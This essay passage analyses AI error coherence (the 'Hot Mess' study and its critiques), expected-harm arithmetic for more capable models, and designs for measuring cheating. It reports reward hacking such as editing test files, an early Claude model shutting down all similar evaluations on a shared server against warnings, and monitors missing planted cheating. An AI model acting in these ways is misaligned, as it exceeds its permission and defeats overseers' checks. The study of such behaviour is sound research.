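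Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, measured AI models' errors directly. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as choosing the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error.

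If a model's program passes a test in 80% of attempts, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average squared error is 0.20. The bias² is (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The incoherence is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 80%.

For any single pass-or-fail test, this measure equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from passing 20% of the time to 80% is scored as four times as "incoherent". The team used a measure of this kind for programming tasks and a different formula for multiple-choice questions.

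The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. This was true of all the tasks and leading models in the study, and also when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was about the same.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. They tended to make less coherent errors on the hardest questions, but that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, models imitated a program searching for the lowest point on a surface, and their bias fell faster than their variance as model size increased.

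*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, objects that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The paper's definition also lets a nearly perfect model count as incoherent if almost all of its few errors are inconsistent. RobertM doubts that incoherence in this sense tells us whether such a model would pursue harmful goals. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result for reasoning length. Longer reasoning may make more answers to a question seem plausible to any model, so the result might reflect the questions rather than the models.

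Replying to RobertM's post, members of the team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and that their blog post had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. They still hold that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. The evidence supports this modest claim, but not the original theory that more intelligent agents are generally less coherent.

Even if the theory were right, it would offer little reassurance about reward hacking, because a model that edits the test file whenever it can is perfectly coherent. Hägele and colleagues worry that when a training goal is badly specified, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve.

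### When a lower rate means more harm

More capable models could cheat less often and still do more damage. In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure it had, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs.

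Anthropic gives three reasons for the higher risk. A more capable model can cause more harm when it acts badly, its work is often harder for users to follow, and people give it more freedom. In one case, a researcher asked an early version to stop a single evaluation on a shared server. Because the model could run commands itself instead of only suggesting them, it was able to shut down all similar evaluations that anyone was running, and it did so despite specific warnings to be careful.

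The expected harm depends on three quantities:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of bad acts × average harm per act

These invented figures show how a lower rate can go with greater harm:

| | Tasks | Rate of bad acts | Number of bad acts | Average harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 million | 2% | 20,000 | $100 | $2 million |
| Newer model with the same rate | 1 million | 2% | 20,000 | $1,000 | $20 million |
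| Newer model with a lower rate | 1 million | 0.5% | 5,000 | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Newer model with a lower rate and more use | 3 million | 0.5% | 15,000 | $1,000 | $15 million |

If each bad act does ten times as much damage, the rate of bad acts has to fall by more than 90% before total harm goes down. If use also grows, the rate has to fall even further.

Rare disasters make the average harm from bad acts difficult to estimate. If one bad act in 10,000 costs $50 million, those rare acts alone add $5,000 to the average. Yet a study of 5,000 bad acts would have about a 61% chance of finding no such disaster.

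Anthropic's risk report similarly distinguishes between attempting a harmful act and succeeding at it, and a model must do both to cause the kind of harm it covers. Suppose attempts fall from two to one per million tasks, but the success rate rises from 10% to 40%. Successful acts then double, from 0.2 to 0.4 per million tasks. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

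Likewise, a lower crime rate among intelligent people doesn't guarantee that they do less harm, because one dishonest fund manager can take more money than thousands of shoplifters.

### Methods worth borrowing

The methods used to study people work well for AI, although the findings transfer poorly. AI researchers can separate ability from propensity by comparing how many loopholes a model finds when told to look with how often it uses them unasked, as EleutherAI did.

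AI researchers can also make a more controlled comparison than one between siblings by training identical copies of a model differently. This avoids most of the confounders that complicate the Swedish results.

Researchers can test a monitor by planting known examples of cheating among honest work and counting how many it finds. Suppose it catches 80% of a weak model's cheating and 40% of a strong model's. If the detected cheating rates are 8% for the weak model and 6% for the strong one, and there are no false alarms, the true rates are about 10% and 15%, so the strong model cheats more despite its lower detected rate.

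Researchers can hold the need to cheat constant by using tasks that nobody can solve, or by choosing tasks for each model that it solves without cheating about half the time.

### A study of people and models together

A more direct comparison would give people and models the same puzzles under the same rules. It could work like this:

1. Recruit adults with a wide range of intelligence, including many pairs of siblings, and test each person twice so that the researchers can correct for test errors.
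2. Train several families of AI models, each in several sizes, with the same post-training within a family. Then train extra copies in which only the reinforcement learning differs.
3. Choose puzzles that each person or model solves about half the time, and add some that are impossible.
4. Put an answer file within reach and forbid participants to open it. Tell half of them where it is, and leave the others to find it.
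5. Record every attempt to open the file, including failed ones.

Telling half the participants where the file is removes most of the advantage of skill, so differences within that half should mainly reflect propensity to break rules. The other half would show how much the ability to find a loophole adds to rule-breaking. The researchers could then compare more and less able members of the same human family or the same AI model family.

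The study would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between cheating rates of 10% and 15%. Researchers could easily run one model 680 times, but that would give a precise cheating rate only for that model. To find out how cheating changes with capability, they would need many separately trained models, just as a study of people needs many people.

The researchers still could not make the temptation equal for people and models, because money can tempt a person, while a model has at most a learned tendency to score well. But they could vary the reward and the penalty within each group and see whether more able participants respond more strongly.

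Puzzles would also reveal little about serious harm. Uuk and colleagues warn that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous kinds of AI behaviour both realistically and responsibly. Studies of people have the same limit, since researchers cannot give volunteers a real chance to commit a robbery.
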